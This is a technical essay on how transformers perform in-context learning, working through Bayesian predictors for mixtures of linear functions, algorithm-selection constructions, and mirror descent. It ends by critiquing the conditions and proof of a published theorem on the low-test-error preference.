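In the earlier example, the pairs 1 → 1 and 2 → 4 can be used for training and 3 → 9 for validation. A line through the origin has a least-squares slope of 9/5 on the training pairs. It predicts 5.4 at 3, for a squared error of about 13. The form *y* = *wx*² fits the training pairs with *w* = 1 and predicts 9 exactly. The procedure therefore selects the quadratic and answers 16 at the query 4. If the only alternative to a line were a constant, the constant would predict 2.5 at 3, for a squared error of about 42. The procedure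 would then select the line and answer 7.2, because it selects the form with the lowest validation error even when every available form is wrong.

Once the base algorithms have produced their functions *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f<sub>K</sub>*, three transformer layers are enough to score them and combine the best. Bai and colleagues prove that the expected error *L* of the selected function *f̂* satisfies

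$$L(\hat f)\;\le\;\min_{k}L(f_k)\;+\;\max_{k}\left|\hat L_{\text{val}}(f_k)-L(f_k)\right|\;+\;\gamma$$

The first term is the error of the best available function. The second is the largest gap between a function's validation error and its expected error, and this gap shrinks as the validation part grows. The last, *γ*, is the margin within which the transformer treats two validation errors as equally good. The bound does not assume that any of the functions is correct, so it also covers prompts from an unfamiliar class.

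Validation error also breaks the tie between dense and sparse functions, which arose because every example could be used to fit the dense function. If only 12 of the 16 examples are used for fitting, the best dense estimate misses 8/20 of the true vector's squared length, so its expected error on the other four is 0.4. When the true function is sparse, a sparse fit can have an error near zero. Holding out examples shows which fit generalises, but leaves fewer for fitting.

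Bai and colleagues describe an alternative in which the transformer tests the prompt before it fits anything. In their example, it checks whether every output is 0 or 1. If so, it runs logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Otherwise, it runs linear regression. A single attention layer can perform the check.

This kind of selection does not compare errors. If someone relabelled the two classes as 2 and 3, the test would select linear regression, however badly it fitted. A model that works this way could do very well on familiar mixtures and still show no low-test-error preference on unfamiliar functions.

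### From possible weights to trained ones

Both constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Wang and colleagues make this objection, and add that the construction is complex and somewhat contrived. Bai and colleagues do prove that, with enough training prompts, the transformer with the lowest training loss will predict nearly as well on new prompts as the best transformer of its size. But gradient descent may not reach the lowest loss. Even if it did, the result would guarantee low error only on prompts like those in training, and a network could achieve that without a validation step.

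Bai and colleagues' experiments show that training can at least produce the right behaviour. They trained a GPT-2 model on linear data with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. The best ridge penalty grows with the square of the noise, so it is 25 times as large for the noisier data. The model nearly matched ridge regression with the best penalty for each noise level, which ridge regression with any single penalty could not do. Another model matched least squares on regression prompts and logistic regression on classification prompts. Bai and colleagues infer from such results that the transformer must be selecting algorithms "to some extent", but their experiments didn't identify which selection procedure it used.

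*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives closer evidence, from a different task, of how much weight a trained network gives each alternative. It uses sequences of symbols in which each new symbol depends on one of the last few, chosen at random at each step. The chances of choosing one step back, two steps back and so on are fixed within a sequence but differ between sequences. The table of how one symbol leads to another is the same for every sequence, so the network can store it in its weights, but it has to estimate the chances from the prompt.

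In the first step of their procedure, each earlier position gets credit for each symbol in proportion to how well it predicts that symbol. Suppose the symbol one step back gives the observed one a probability of 0.6, and the symbol two steps back gives it 0.15. Their credits are then 0.8 and 0.2. The procedure averages these credits over the sequence and converts them into weights:

$$\tilde\lambda_g=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar\gamma_g)}{\sum_h\exp(\beta\,\bar\gamma_h)}$$

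Here *γ̄<sub>g</sub>* is the average credit of the position *g* steps back, and *β* is a number learned in training that controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the position with the highest average credit. If the average credits were 0.8 and 0.2 and *β* were 5, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05. This is one step of mirror descent, which is like gradient descent but multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, so they stay positive and sum to 1.

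D'Angelo and Flammarion built a three-layer transformer that carries out this step exactly, then trained other three-layer transformers from scratch. The trained models predicted as accurately as the constructed one and had similar attention patterns, and their first layer had learned something close to the true symbol table. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than Bai and colleagues have, because it covers the network's internals as well as its errors.

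It also supports the idea of graded weighting, in which options that fit the prompt better gain weight and the others keep some weight. One step approximates the ideal predictor well for short sequences but less well for longer ones. A five-layer transformer performed about as well as two steps, but D'Angelo and Flammarion present this as a comparison of performance and don't claim that the network takes two steps.

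The task differs from choosing a function class. The symbols are discrete, every sequence uses the same table, and the weights apply to positions. Several positions influence each sequence, so a blend remains correct however long the prompt is. In the experiments with mixed function classes, one function generates the whole prompt, so the right answer is usually to settle on one class as the examples accumulate.

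### Why the two studies seem to disagree

On functions outside their pretraining mixtures, Yadlowsky and colleagues saw erratic predictions, while Wang and colleagues saw a mixed model do about as well as the best single-class model. The results differ partly because the two groups measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared their model's average error with that of other models. A mixed model can match the best single-class model and still predict badly, if that model is also bad. Yadlowsky and colleagues plotted predictions for individual prompts across a range of inputs, which makes wild swings easy to see, but a few plots are not enough to judge the average error.

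The measures can't explain the whole difference, though. One example is the average of a line with slope 1 and a wave with height and frequency 1. With standard Gaussian inputs, the best line leaves a third of this function's mean squared output unexplained, while the best single wave leaves two thirds. By this measure, the line fits better here than the best linear function fits a cubic. A model with a low-test-error preference should fall back on the line, as the model trained only on lines roughly did. The mixed model's predictions were erratic instead, which counts against the preference as a general rule.

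The classes in each mixture offer a better explanation. Wang and colleagues don't report how wide their ReLU networks were, but if they were wide enough, they could fit almost any prompt of 100 examples, so the mixture would almost always contain a function that fits. A line through the origin has one adjustable number and a wave has two, so three examples from the sum of a line and a wave almost always rule out both classes. No training prompt was like this, so the training loss did not determine what the model should do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the similar point that if pretraining rarely covers a region between task families, it may provide little evidence for which algorithm the model should apply there.

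Mistakes in selecting a function are also easier to see with waves. Waves with frequencies 1 and 1.25 and the same height agree at *x* = 0 but have opposite values at *x* = 2. Shifting a little weight from one wave to the other can therefore change a model's prediction completely, while a similar shift between two lines with nearly equal slopes would hardly change it. So the erratic plots could come from a model that still selects among its pretraining functions, but unstably.

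To test this, one could add a flexible third class, such as small neural networks with one input, to the mixture of lines and waves. If the erratic predictions on sums disappeared, the good result of Wang and colleagues would probably be due to the ReLU networks in their mixture. If the predictions stayed erratic, the difference would more likely come from the waves or from how each group measured success. The plots also suggest, but do not establish, that the mixed model does worse on these sums than the best single-class model. Reporting its average error next to that of the line-only model would show whether it does.

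## Why would the best possible predictor favour the function that fits the prompt?

The mixture experiments don't settle whether trained networks select functions by their error on the prompt, but theory gives a reason to expect it. Pretraining lowers a network's average squared error on the pretraining data, so a well-trained network should come close to the predictor with the lowest possible average error. That predictor follows from Bayes' rule, and in simple cases it gives more weight to the pretraining functions that fit the prompt better.

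The ideal predictor answers with an average. Suppose several answers *y* are still possible once the model has the prompt and the query. The expected squared error of giving the single answer *c* is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-c)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(y)+(\mathbb{E}[y]-c)^2$$

The first term is the same for every *c*, and the second is zero when *c* is the mean. In the earlier example, the model has only the functions *y* = 2*x* and *y* = −*x*, which give 8 and −4 at the query 4. If the prompt leaves a 75% chance that the first is right, the best prediction is the mean, 5, even though 5 is certainly wrong. The ideal predictor therefore has to work out how probable each function is, given the prompt, but doesn't have to pick one.

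### How Lin and Lee model the pretraining data

Those probabilities depend on what the pretraining data contain. Lin and Lee assume that every pretraining function is linear and that the functions form clusters, or components. Component *m* has a typical coefficient vector *w<sub>m</sub>*, its centre, and a typical input location *μ<sub>m</sub>*. In their own illustration, one component has slopes near 1 and inputs around 1, and the other has slopes near −1 and inputs around −1. Each pretraining sequence arises in four steps:

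1. Pick component *m* with probability *π<sub>m</sub>*.
2. Draw the coefficients *w* from a Gaussian around *w<sub>m</sub>* with variance *σ<sub>w</sub>*², and an input mean *μ* from a Gaussian around *μ<sub>m</sub>* with variance *σ<sub>μ</sub>*².
3. Draw each input *x* from a Gaussian around *μ* with variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*².
4. Compute each output as *w*·*x* plus Gaussian noise with variance *σ<sub>y</sub>*².

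With these assumptions the ideal predictor has an exact formula:

$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}\cdot\sum_m\tilde\pi_m\,\tilde w_m$$

Here *π̃<sub>m</sub>* is the probability that the sequence came from component *m*, given the prompt and the query input, and the vector *w̃<sub>m</sub>* is the best estimate of the coefficients if it did. The prompt can change the prediction by changing the weights of the components, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting, and by moving the estimate within each component away from the centre and towards the examples, which they call shifting. They call it "task retrieval" when re-weighting has the larger effect and "task learning" when shifting does.

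Wang and colleagues build their theorem on the same model. (The numerical examples below are original calculations from the formulas, not results from either paper.)

### Two fixed functions

The preference is easiest to derive when the components have no spread (*σ<sub>w</sub>*² = 0), so each contains a single function. Suppose also that the inputs have the same distribution in every component, so they don't help identify which component the sequence came from. The best possible predictor then uses the prompt only to re-weight the components.

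If function *f* produced the prompt, each output *y<sub>i</sub>* is *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) plus Gaussian noise. Its probability density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i-f(x_i))^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

The noise is independent from one example to the next, so the densities multiply and the squared errors in the exponents add up. Write *E<sub>f</sub>* for the summed squared error of *f* over the prompt, which is *T* times its prompt error. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of function *a* against function *b*, on a log scale:

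$$\log\frac{\tilde\pi_a}{\tilde\pi_b}=\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}+\frac{E_b-E_a}{2\sigma_y^2}$$

The first term comes from pretraining and is zero if the two functions were equally common there. The second is positive whenever *a* has the lower prompt error. Lin and Lee derive the same expression for the second term in the limit of small spread, but it also holds when the functions are nonlinear and when neither is right.

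Suppose the noise variance is 1, both functions were equally common in pretraining, and their squared errors average 1.5 and 2.0 per example. After four examples, the summed errors are 6 and 8. The log-odds are (8 − 6)/2 = 1, so the odds are *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of the function with the smaller error. After 20 examples, the summed errors are 30 and 40, the log-odds are 5, and the odds are about 148 to 1. Because the odds multiply with each example, a modest advantage in fit leads to near certainty after enough examples.

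How quickly the best possible predictor comes to favour the function that fits the prompt depends on the noise in the pretraining data. With a noise variance of 4 instead of 1, the same 20 examples give odds of only 3.5 to 1, because noise alone could easily account for errors of this size. So if two models are close to ideal and were pretrained on the same functions with different amounts of noise, they should respond differently to the same prompt.

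Squaring the errors also makes the odds sensitive to a single bad example. Suppose the twenty-first example contains a typo, so that the better function misses its output by 5 and the worse one by 3. This adds (9 − 25)/2 = −8 to the log-odds, which drop from 5 to −3. The odds now favour the worse function by 20 to 1, although it fitted the first 20 examples less well.

### Bayesian learning when every option is wrong

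Both functions in this example are wrong. The true function's average squared error would settle at the noise variance, 1, while theirs stay at 1.5 and 2.0. But the weights must add up to 1, so they measure only how probable the functions are relative to each other and can't show that all of them are wrong. Odds of 148 to 1 mean that *a* is much more probable than *b* if one of them produced the prompt.

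Statisticians call this misspecification. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that with enough data the posterior (the updated probabilities) is confined to a set of options, even if none of them is true. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that Berk connected this set to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Among the options the prior allows, the set contains those closest to the true distribution of the data by this measure. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer families of models and gave conditions for how quickly the posterior concentrates.

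With Gaussian noise of a fixed variance, the closest option by this measure is the function with the lowest expected squared error. This is because the negative log of the density above is the squared error divided by 2*σ<sub>y</sub>*², plus a constant, and minimising its average is the same as minimising the divergence. So for fixed functions, the low-test-error preference is a special case of a sixty-year-old result. Wang and colleagues add the claim that it describes in-context learning.

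The weight goes to the best single function, which is not necessarily the best way to combine them. Suppose that at every input *a* is 0.71 too high and *b* is 1 too low, which together with the noise gives exactly the average errors of 1.5 and 2.0 in the example. A blend with 59% of the weight on *a* would be exactly right. If the errors on the prompt match these averages, the ideal predictor does this:

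| Examples in the prompt | Weight on *a* | Squared error at the query, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 99.3% | 0.48 |

More examples make this prediction worse. They are good evidence about which function is better, but the ideal predictor treats them as evidence about which one is *true*, so it stops using a blend of the functions that happened to work.

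If the two functions are equally wrong, chance determines which one the predictor favours. Let *a* be 1 too high everywhere and *b* 1 too low, again with a noise variance of 1. An example with noise *ε* changes the log-odds by 2*ε*, so after *T* examples the log-odds have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2√*T*. After 100 examples the standard deviation is 20, and there is an 88% chance that one of the functions is favoured by more than 20 to 1. The correct weights are 50% each, which the predictor had before it saw any examples.

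*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a similar case with two equally bad distributions, in which a Bayesian can become strongly convinced that one is better. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) offers this overconfidence as an explanation for why Bayesian methods attach spuriously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same problem in macroeconomics and neuroscience. Berk earlier gave an example in which the posterior keeps shifting among the surviving options.

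If a language model were close to ideal in this sense, its confidence after a long prompt would be poor evidence that it had found the right rule, because it might only have found the least bad one.

### Components with spread

Real pretraining data contain families of similar functions rather than a few fixed ones, so *σ<sub>w</sub>*² should be above zero. The prompt then does two things at once, and the result has a simple form when the inputs are evenly spread, in the sense that

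$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}x_i x_i^{\top}=T\,I$$

The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfy this exactly, and standard Gaussian inputs satisfy it approximately when there are many more examples than coefficients. Under this condition the least-squares fit to the prompt, *w*<sub>LS</sub>, is the average of *y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, and the summed error of a component's centre splits into two parts:

$$E_m=R+T\,\lVert w_{\text{LS}}-w_m\rVert^2$$

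*R* is the error that no linear function can remove. It is the same for every component, so the comparison depends only on the distance between each component's centre and the least-squares fit.

If the prompt came from component *m*, how far from the centre would we expect the fit to be? The true coefficients differ from *w<sub>m</sub>* with variance *σ<sub>w</sub>*² in each direction, and noise moves the fit away from the true coefficients with variance *σ<sub>y</sub>*²/*T*. The fit is therefore Gaussian around *w<sub>m</sub>* with variance *σ<sub>w</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²/*T*. Comparing its density under *a* and under *b*, and writing *δ<sub>w</sub>* for the ratio *σ<sub>w</sub>*²/*σ<sub>y</sub>*², gives

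$$\log\frac{\tilde\pi_a}{\tilde\pi_b}=\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}+\frac{E_b-E_a}{2\sigma_y^2\,(1+T\delta_w)}$$

This formula differs from the earlier one only in the factor 1 + *Tδ<sub>w</sub>*, which grows with the number of examples. The component with the lower prompt error still gains weight, but each additional example adds less.

The estimate within a component combines two sources of information about the coefficients, the centre with variance *σ<sub>w</sub>*² and the least-squares fit with variance *σ<sub>y</sub>*²/*T*. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

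$$\tilde w_m=\frac{w_m+T\delta_w\,w_{\text{LS}}}{1+T\delta_w}$$

The centre and the fit have equal weight when *T* = 1/*δ<sub>w</sub>*. If functions within a component differ a lot compared with the noise, this takes only one or two examples. With *δ<sub>w</sub>* = 1/256, the smallest value Lin and Lee tested, it takes 256.

The next table repeats the example, but the average errors of 1.5 and 2.0 now belong to the centres of two components. It compares fixed functions with components whose *δ<sub>w</sub>* is 0.25.

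| Examples in the prompt | Odds for *a*, fixed functions | Odds for *a*, with spread | Share of the least-squares fit in each estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 148 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 83% |
| 100 | 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 96% |

With spread, the odds never get past 2.7 to 1 however long the prompt is. The log-odds from the prompt approach a limit that depends only on how far each centre is from the fit:

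$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{LS}}-w_b\rVert^2-\lVert w_{\text{LS}}-w_a\rVert^2}{2\sigma_w^2}$$

A long prompt shows almost exactly which linear function fits best, but a function at that distance from both centres could have come from either component. Once the coefficients are known, further examples provide no more evidence about which component the function came from.

As the prompt gets longer, all the components converge on the same least-squares fit. The estimates from components *a* and *b* differ by (*w<sub>a</sub>* − *w<sub>b</sub>*)/(1 + *Tδ<sub>w</sub>*), so with *δ<sub>w</sub>* = 0.25 the gap shrinks to a sixth of its original size after 20 examples and 1/26 after 100. Once the estimates are nearly identical, changing their weights in the blend barely changes the prediction. In this model, the low-test-error preference therefore matters mostly for short prompts.

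The ideal predictor stays limited to linear functions however many examples the prompt contains. Every *w̃<sub>m</sub>* is a vector of coefficients, and so is any blend of them, which makes the prediction linear in the query. On the earlier quadratic prompts, the ideal predictor's expected squared error therefore stays at 60 or more, like that of any linear fit without an intercept. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) makes the same distinction for Bayesian statistics in general, explaining that more data reduce the influence of the prior but usually can't correct a model of the wrong form. In Lin and Lee's model, the centres are part of the prior and linearity is part of the form.

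### What the error of a centre leaves out

The error in these formulas is that of the function at the centre of each component. If the components are wide, each contains functions that fit the prompt about as well as least squares does, so comparing their best fits wouldn't distinguish them. The components would differ in how typical such a well-fitting function is of each one.

Lin and Lee also give every component the same width. If the widths differ, they affect a component's probability as well as its error does. Suppose two components are centred at zero, one with *σ<sub>w</sub>*² = 1 and the other with *σ<sub>w</sub>*² = 0.05, and the noise variance is 1. Their centres are the same function, so they have the same prompt error. Yet with a single coefficient, 20 evenly spread examples and a least-squares slope of 0.1, the narrow component is about 3 times as probable as the wide one,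 because slopes near 0.1 are much more common in it. The same effect broke the tie between sparse and dense functions. A preference for low prompt error is therefore only part of what Bayes' rule implies for a mixture of different function classes.

The condition on the inputs also matters, because when they vary more in some directions than in others, each direction is discounted by its own factor instead of the common factor 1 + *Tδ<sub>w</sub>*. Errors in the directions where the inputs vary most then count for less than their size suggests. Wang and colleagues' theorem does not cover such prompts, because for components with spread, one of its conditions holds only when the inputs are evenly spread.

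### The inputs as evidence

So far the inputs have given no clue about the component. In Lin and Lee's full model they do, because each component has its own typical input location. A prompt whose inputs are close to *μ<sub>a</sub>* is evidence for *a* before anyone looks at a single output. This adds a second term to the log-odds of *a* over *b*:

$$\Psi_\mu=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T+1}\lVert\mu_b-x_i\rVert^2-\sum_{i=1}^{T+1}\lVert\mu_a-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_x^2\,\big(1+(T+1)\delta_\mu\big)},\qquad\delta_\mu=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_x^2}$$

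The sums run to *T* + 1 because they include the query, whose position is known even though its output isn't. The term has the same structure as the prompt-error term, but with distances between inputs and typical locations in place of errors, and it levels off in the same way. Wang and colleagues call its effect the similar-input-distribution preference.

The two preferences can conflict, and the one for similar inputs can win. Set all the variances to 1, make the two components equally common, and let

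- component *a* have inputs around (−1, 0) and coefficients around (0, 1)
- component *b* have inputs around (1, 0) and coefficients around (1, 0)

The prompt contains the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) with outputs 1 and −1, and the query is (1, 0). The centre of *a* fits both outputs exactly and gives 0 at the query. The centre of *b* predicts 1 for both examples, so it misses the second by 2 and has a summed squared error of 4.

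With two examples and *δ<sub>w</sub>* = 1, the prompt-error term is 4/(2 × 3), or 0.67, in favour of *a*. But all three inputs are closer to the typical input of *b*. Their summed squared distance is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 from the typical input of *b* and 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 from that of *a*, so the input term is (2 − 14)/(2 × 4), or −1.5. The total is −0.83, which gives *b* about 70% of the weight even though *a* has no prompt error.

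The error in the prediction is smaller than the weights suggest. The least-squares fit is (0, 1), the same as the centre of *a*, so the estimate for *a* stays there and predicts 0. Shifting moves the estimate for *b* from (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3), which predicts 1/3 at the query. With 70% of the weight on *b*, the blended prediction is 0.70 × 1/3, or 0.23. Without the inputs as evidence, *b* would get 34% of the weight and the prediction would be 0.11.

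A longer prompt doesn't restore *a*'s lead. The table shows the effect of repeating the same two examples, and of setting *σ<sub>w</sub>*² and *σ<sub>μ</sub>*² both to 0.01 instead of 1. The right answer is 0 in every case.

| Examples in the prompt | Weight on *b*, spread 1 | Prediction | Weight on *b*, spread 0.01 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.73 | 88% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.23 | 98% | 0.96 |
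| 20 | 72% | 0.03 | over 99.9% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 73% | 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.50 |

With a spread of 1, the weight on the wrong component barely changes while the prediction becomes almost perfect. All of the lasting improvement comes from shifting. Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the predictor had chosen the wrong function, even though its error looks like that of the right one.

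With the small spread, the prediction worsens from 0.88 to 0.96 before it improves, and is still at 0.50 after 100 examples. The first examples mainly increase the weight of the wrong component, and shifting is only halfway complete after about 100 examples. Lin and Lee call this pattern early ascent. They prove that it occurs when the spreads are small enough and the component that best matches the prompt overall has a higher error than the prediction without examples. In one of their calculations, the weight of the misleading component kept growing up to 32 examples. They propose early ascent as an explanation for similar rises in language models' error.

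### Whether networks follow the formula

A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor described above. To test how close the approximation can be, Lin and Lee trained a 10-layer transformer on about 7.7 million sequences from their model and compared its predictions with the exact formula. The two were close across a range of spreads, but the match became harder to achieve as they increased the number of components (up to 20) and input dimensions (up to 32). The prompts in this comparison came from linear functions, so it shows little about prompts from other classes.

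Wang and colleagues also computed the weights for prompts from another class, a two-layer ReLU network, using four linear components in three dimensions at five levels of spread. When the components shared the same inputs but had different centres, such as (5, 5, 5) and (−5, 5, 5), those with lower prompt error received more weight. When only the inputs differed, the components with the closest inputs received more weight. These weights come from the exact formula, so the exercise checks the mathematics, not how a network behaves. In the second case, the weights also couldn't have affected the prediction, because components with the same centre and spread have the same estimate.

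Better training may not close the remaining gap because, as with the sums of lines and waves, the training loss hardly constrains a network on prompts that pretraining is unlikely to contain. For the prompt 1 → 1, 2 → 4, 3 → 9, the best line through the origin leaves a summed squared error of 5.4. If pretraining consisted of such lines plus noise with variance 0.01, this prompt would be about 10<sup>118</sup> times less likely than one with the same inputs and outputs exactly on that line. The ideal predictor would still have a definite answer for it, but a network could give any answer without measurably changing its training loss. With a noise variance of 1, the prompt would be only 15 times less likely, and training would include plenty of prompts about as far from a line.

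Bayes' rule is a good reason to expect the preference after noisy pretraining, but a much weaker one after pretraining with little noise. The GPT-2 experiments of Wang and colleagues had no noise. When a model pretrained on linear functions is given 30 examples of a quadratic function, no function in its pretraining data fits the prompt. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so the ideal predictor is undefined.

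One way to give it a value is to assume a tiny amount of noise and shrink that noise towards zero. The ratio *δ<sub>w</sub>* then grows without limit, and every component's estimate approaches the least-squares fit. This agrees with the linear-trained model's error, which peaks at 20 examples, since a predictor that allowed for substantial noise would keep its estimates near the centres and have a much lower peak. The network seems to treat an impossible prompt as a barely possible one. Its training loss did not require this, so the explanation probably lies in the architecture or in how gradient descent finds solutions.

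## What does the published theorem prove, and where does it fail?

The theorem behind the low-test-error preference is about the ideal predictor for Lin and Lee's clustered pretraining data and does not involve a transformer. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because the result then holds for any architecture. But the theorem applies to a real network only to the extent that the network approximates the ideal predictor.

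Let Ψ<sub>w</sub> be the part of the log-odds of component *a* against component *b* that comes from the prompt's outputs. Suppose the function at the centre of *a* has a prompt error no higher than the one at the centre of *b*. According to the theorem, if the prompt also meets three conditions, then

$$\Psi_w(a,b)\ge 0$$

So the outputs don't count against *a*, but *a* doesn't necessarily end up with most of the weight. If *a* was a hundredth as common as *b* in pretraining and Ψ<sub>w</sub> is 1, the odds of *a* against *b* rise from 1:100 to about 2.7:100.

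The theorem, its conditions and its proof are the same in the December 2024 preprint and the ICLR 2025 version, but the conference abstract makes a stronger claim. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues wrote that ICL tends to implement the pretraining function that "yields low test error". In the conference version, they wrote that it tends to select the one that "minimizes test error". In that version they also wrote that the process occurs "independent of the downstream test distribution", although all three of the theorem's conditions restrict the test prompt.

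(The checks of the proof and the worked examples below are original calculations.)

### The three conditions

Wang and colleagues describe their conditions as mild:

- **Eigenvalue condition:** for every example, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix *x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> is at least 1.
- **Even-spread condition:** (*I* + *Tδ<sub>w</sub>I*)(*I* + *δ<sub>w</sub>*Σ*x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>)<sup>−1</sup> = *I*. This simplifies to Σ*x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> = *TI*, the condition used earlier to derive the preference for components with spread.
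- **Sign condition:** the inputs, outputs and centres satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}2(w_a-w_b)^{\top}x_i\,y_i\;\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(x_j^{\top}x_i\frac{y_j}{y_i}-x_i^{\top}x_i\right)\ge 0$$

No prompt with two or more input dimensions can meet the eigenvalue condition, because the matrix *x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> maps any vector orthogonal to *x<sub>i</sub>* to zero, so its smallest eigenvalue is 0. In one dimension, the condition requires every squared input to be at least 1, while even spread requires the squared inputs to average exactly 1, so every input must be 1 or −1. Lin and Lee's model also gives every centre length 1, so the only possible centres are 1 and −1, and the theorem, read literally, compares *y* = *x* with *y* = −*x* at the inputs 1 and −1.

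Wang and colleagues can't have intended this. They call the matrix a covariance matrix, so they may have meant the condition to apply to the average of *xx*<sup>⊤</sup> over the input distribution, and standard Gaussian inputs would satisfy that. But the proof applies the condition to each example separately.

The even-spread condition can be met, but inputs drawn at random from a continuous distribution in two or more dimensions will almost never meet it exactly. A prompt with fewer examples than coefficients can't meet it at all, because its inputs leave some directions uncovered. This is a problem because the preference matters most for short prompts in Lin and Lee's model.

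The sign condition is hard to interpret as written, but it becomes simple if all the inputs have the same length. With even spread, their squared length must then be *d*, the number of coefficients. Since the centres have length 1, the left side of the condition reduces to

$$-(d-1)\times\big(\text{prompt error of }b-\text{prompt error of }a\big)$$

When *d* is 2 or more, this is non-negative only if *b* fits at least as well as *a*. The theorem assumes that *a* fits at least as well as *b*, so for such inputs it covers only ties.

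In one example, the inputs are (√2, 0) and (0, √2), the outputs are 0.9√2 and 0.1√2, and the centres are *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1). The prompt errors are 0.02 for *a* and 1.62 for *b*, so *a* fits far better. The left side of the sign condition is −1.6, so the theorem doesn't apply. Its conclusion still holds, because with all variances equal to 1, Ψ<sub>w</sub> is about 0.53.

### Where the proof goes wrong

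Wang and colleagues first reduce the claim to a comparison of distances. They need to show that the centre of *b* is at least as far from the average of *y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* as the centre of *a* is, with distances weighted by the inputs. Under even spread, the difference between the two squared distances, divided by *T*, equals the difference in prompt error, so the proof could have ended there.

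Instead they go through an intermediate quantity, which works out to

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[\big(w_b\cdot x_i-\lVert x_i\rVert^2y_i\big)^2-\big(w_a\cdot x_i-\lVert x_i\rVert^2y_i\big)^2\Big]$$

The intermediate quantity scores each centre against the outputs multiplied by ‖*x<sub>i</sub>*‖², which is the wrong target unless the inputs have length 1. The sign condition is meant to ensure that the difference in distances is at least this quantity, and the eigenvalue condition that this quantity is at least the difference in prompt error. For evenly spread inputs of equal length, the difference in distances equals the difference in prompt error, but the intermediate quantity is *d* times as large. The proof therefore requires a positive number to be at least *d* times itself, which is impossible when *d* > 1. In the example above, it requires 1.6 to be at least 3.2.

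The step that uses the eigenvalue condition has a separate flaw. Wang and colleagues argue that *x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> − *I* is positive semidefinite. A matrix *M* is positive semidefinite if *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*Mu* ≥ 0 for every vector *u*. But the proof depends on the sign of *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*Mv* for two different vectors, *w<sub>a</sub>* + *w<sub>b</sub>* − 2*x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>* and *w<sub>b</sub>* − *w<sub>a</sub>*, and this can be negative. For example, the identity matrix is positive semidefinite, but *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*Iv* = −‖*u*‖² when *v* = −*u*. So the step wouldn't follow even if some prompt met the eigenvalue condition in two dimensions.

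A smaller error affects the size of the preference. The proof applies the Sherman–Morrison formula to the sum of all *T* outer products *xx*<sup>⊤</sup>, but the formula gives the inverse of a matrix after adding only one. Under even spread, this produces a factor of *Tδ<sub>w</sub>*/(1 + *dTδ<sub>w</sub>*) instead of the correct *Tδ<sub>w</sub>*/(1 + *Tδ<sub>w</sub>*). With 20 coefficients, 20 examples and *δ<sub>w</sub>* = 0.25, the factor is 0.05 instead of 0.83. Both factors are positive, so the error doesn't change the sign of Ψ<sub>w</sub>.

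(The proof also cites a "condition 4" that the list of three doesn't contain. The references make sense if a condition on the input distribution once stood first in the list and later moved into the statement of the theorem.)

### Even spread is enough

The conclusion is still true. Under even spread, by the formula derived earlier, Ψ<sub>w</sub> equals the summed squared error of *b*'s centre minus that of *a*'s centre, all divided by a positive number. Ψ<sub>w</sub> is therefore positive exactly when *a* has the lower prompt error. This holds whatever function produced the outputs, and the centres don't need to have length 1. Deleting the other two conditions leaves the theorem correct and shortens its proof to one line.

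### How uneven inputs reverse the preference

Without even spread, the component whose centre has the higher prompt error can gain weight. This can happen with just two examples. Suppose the inputs are (10, 0) and (0, 1), with outputs 0 and −0.96, and the centres are *a* = (0.28, −0.96) and *b* = (0, 1), both of length 1. Let *σ<sub>w</sub>*² and *σ<sub>y</sub>*² equal 1, and let the two components have the same inputs and be equally common in pretraining.

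| Centre | Miss at (10, 0) | Miss at (0, 1) | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2.8 | 0 | 7.84 |
| *b* | 0 | 1.96 | 3.84 |

By prompt error, *b* is clearly better. But the ideal predictor favours *a* by about 2.5 to 1.

The reason is that functions within a component differ from its centre, and at a large input even a small difference in the coefficients changes the output a lot. The first coefficient varies within each component with a standard deviation of 1, so the outputs at (10, 0) have a standard deviation of about 10, and a miss of 2.8 is unremarkable. A miss of 1.96 at (0, 1) is more surprising, because the outputs there have a standard deviation of only about 1.4. Component *a* contains many functions that fit both examples, and they are more typical of *a* than the well-fitting functions in *b* are of *b*.

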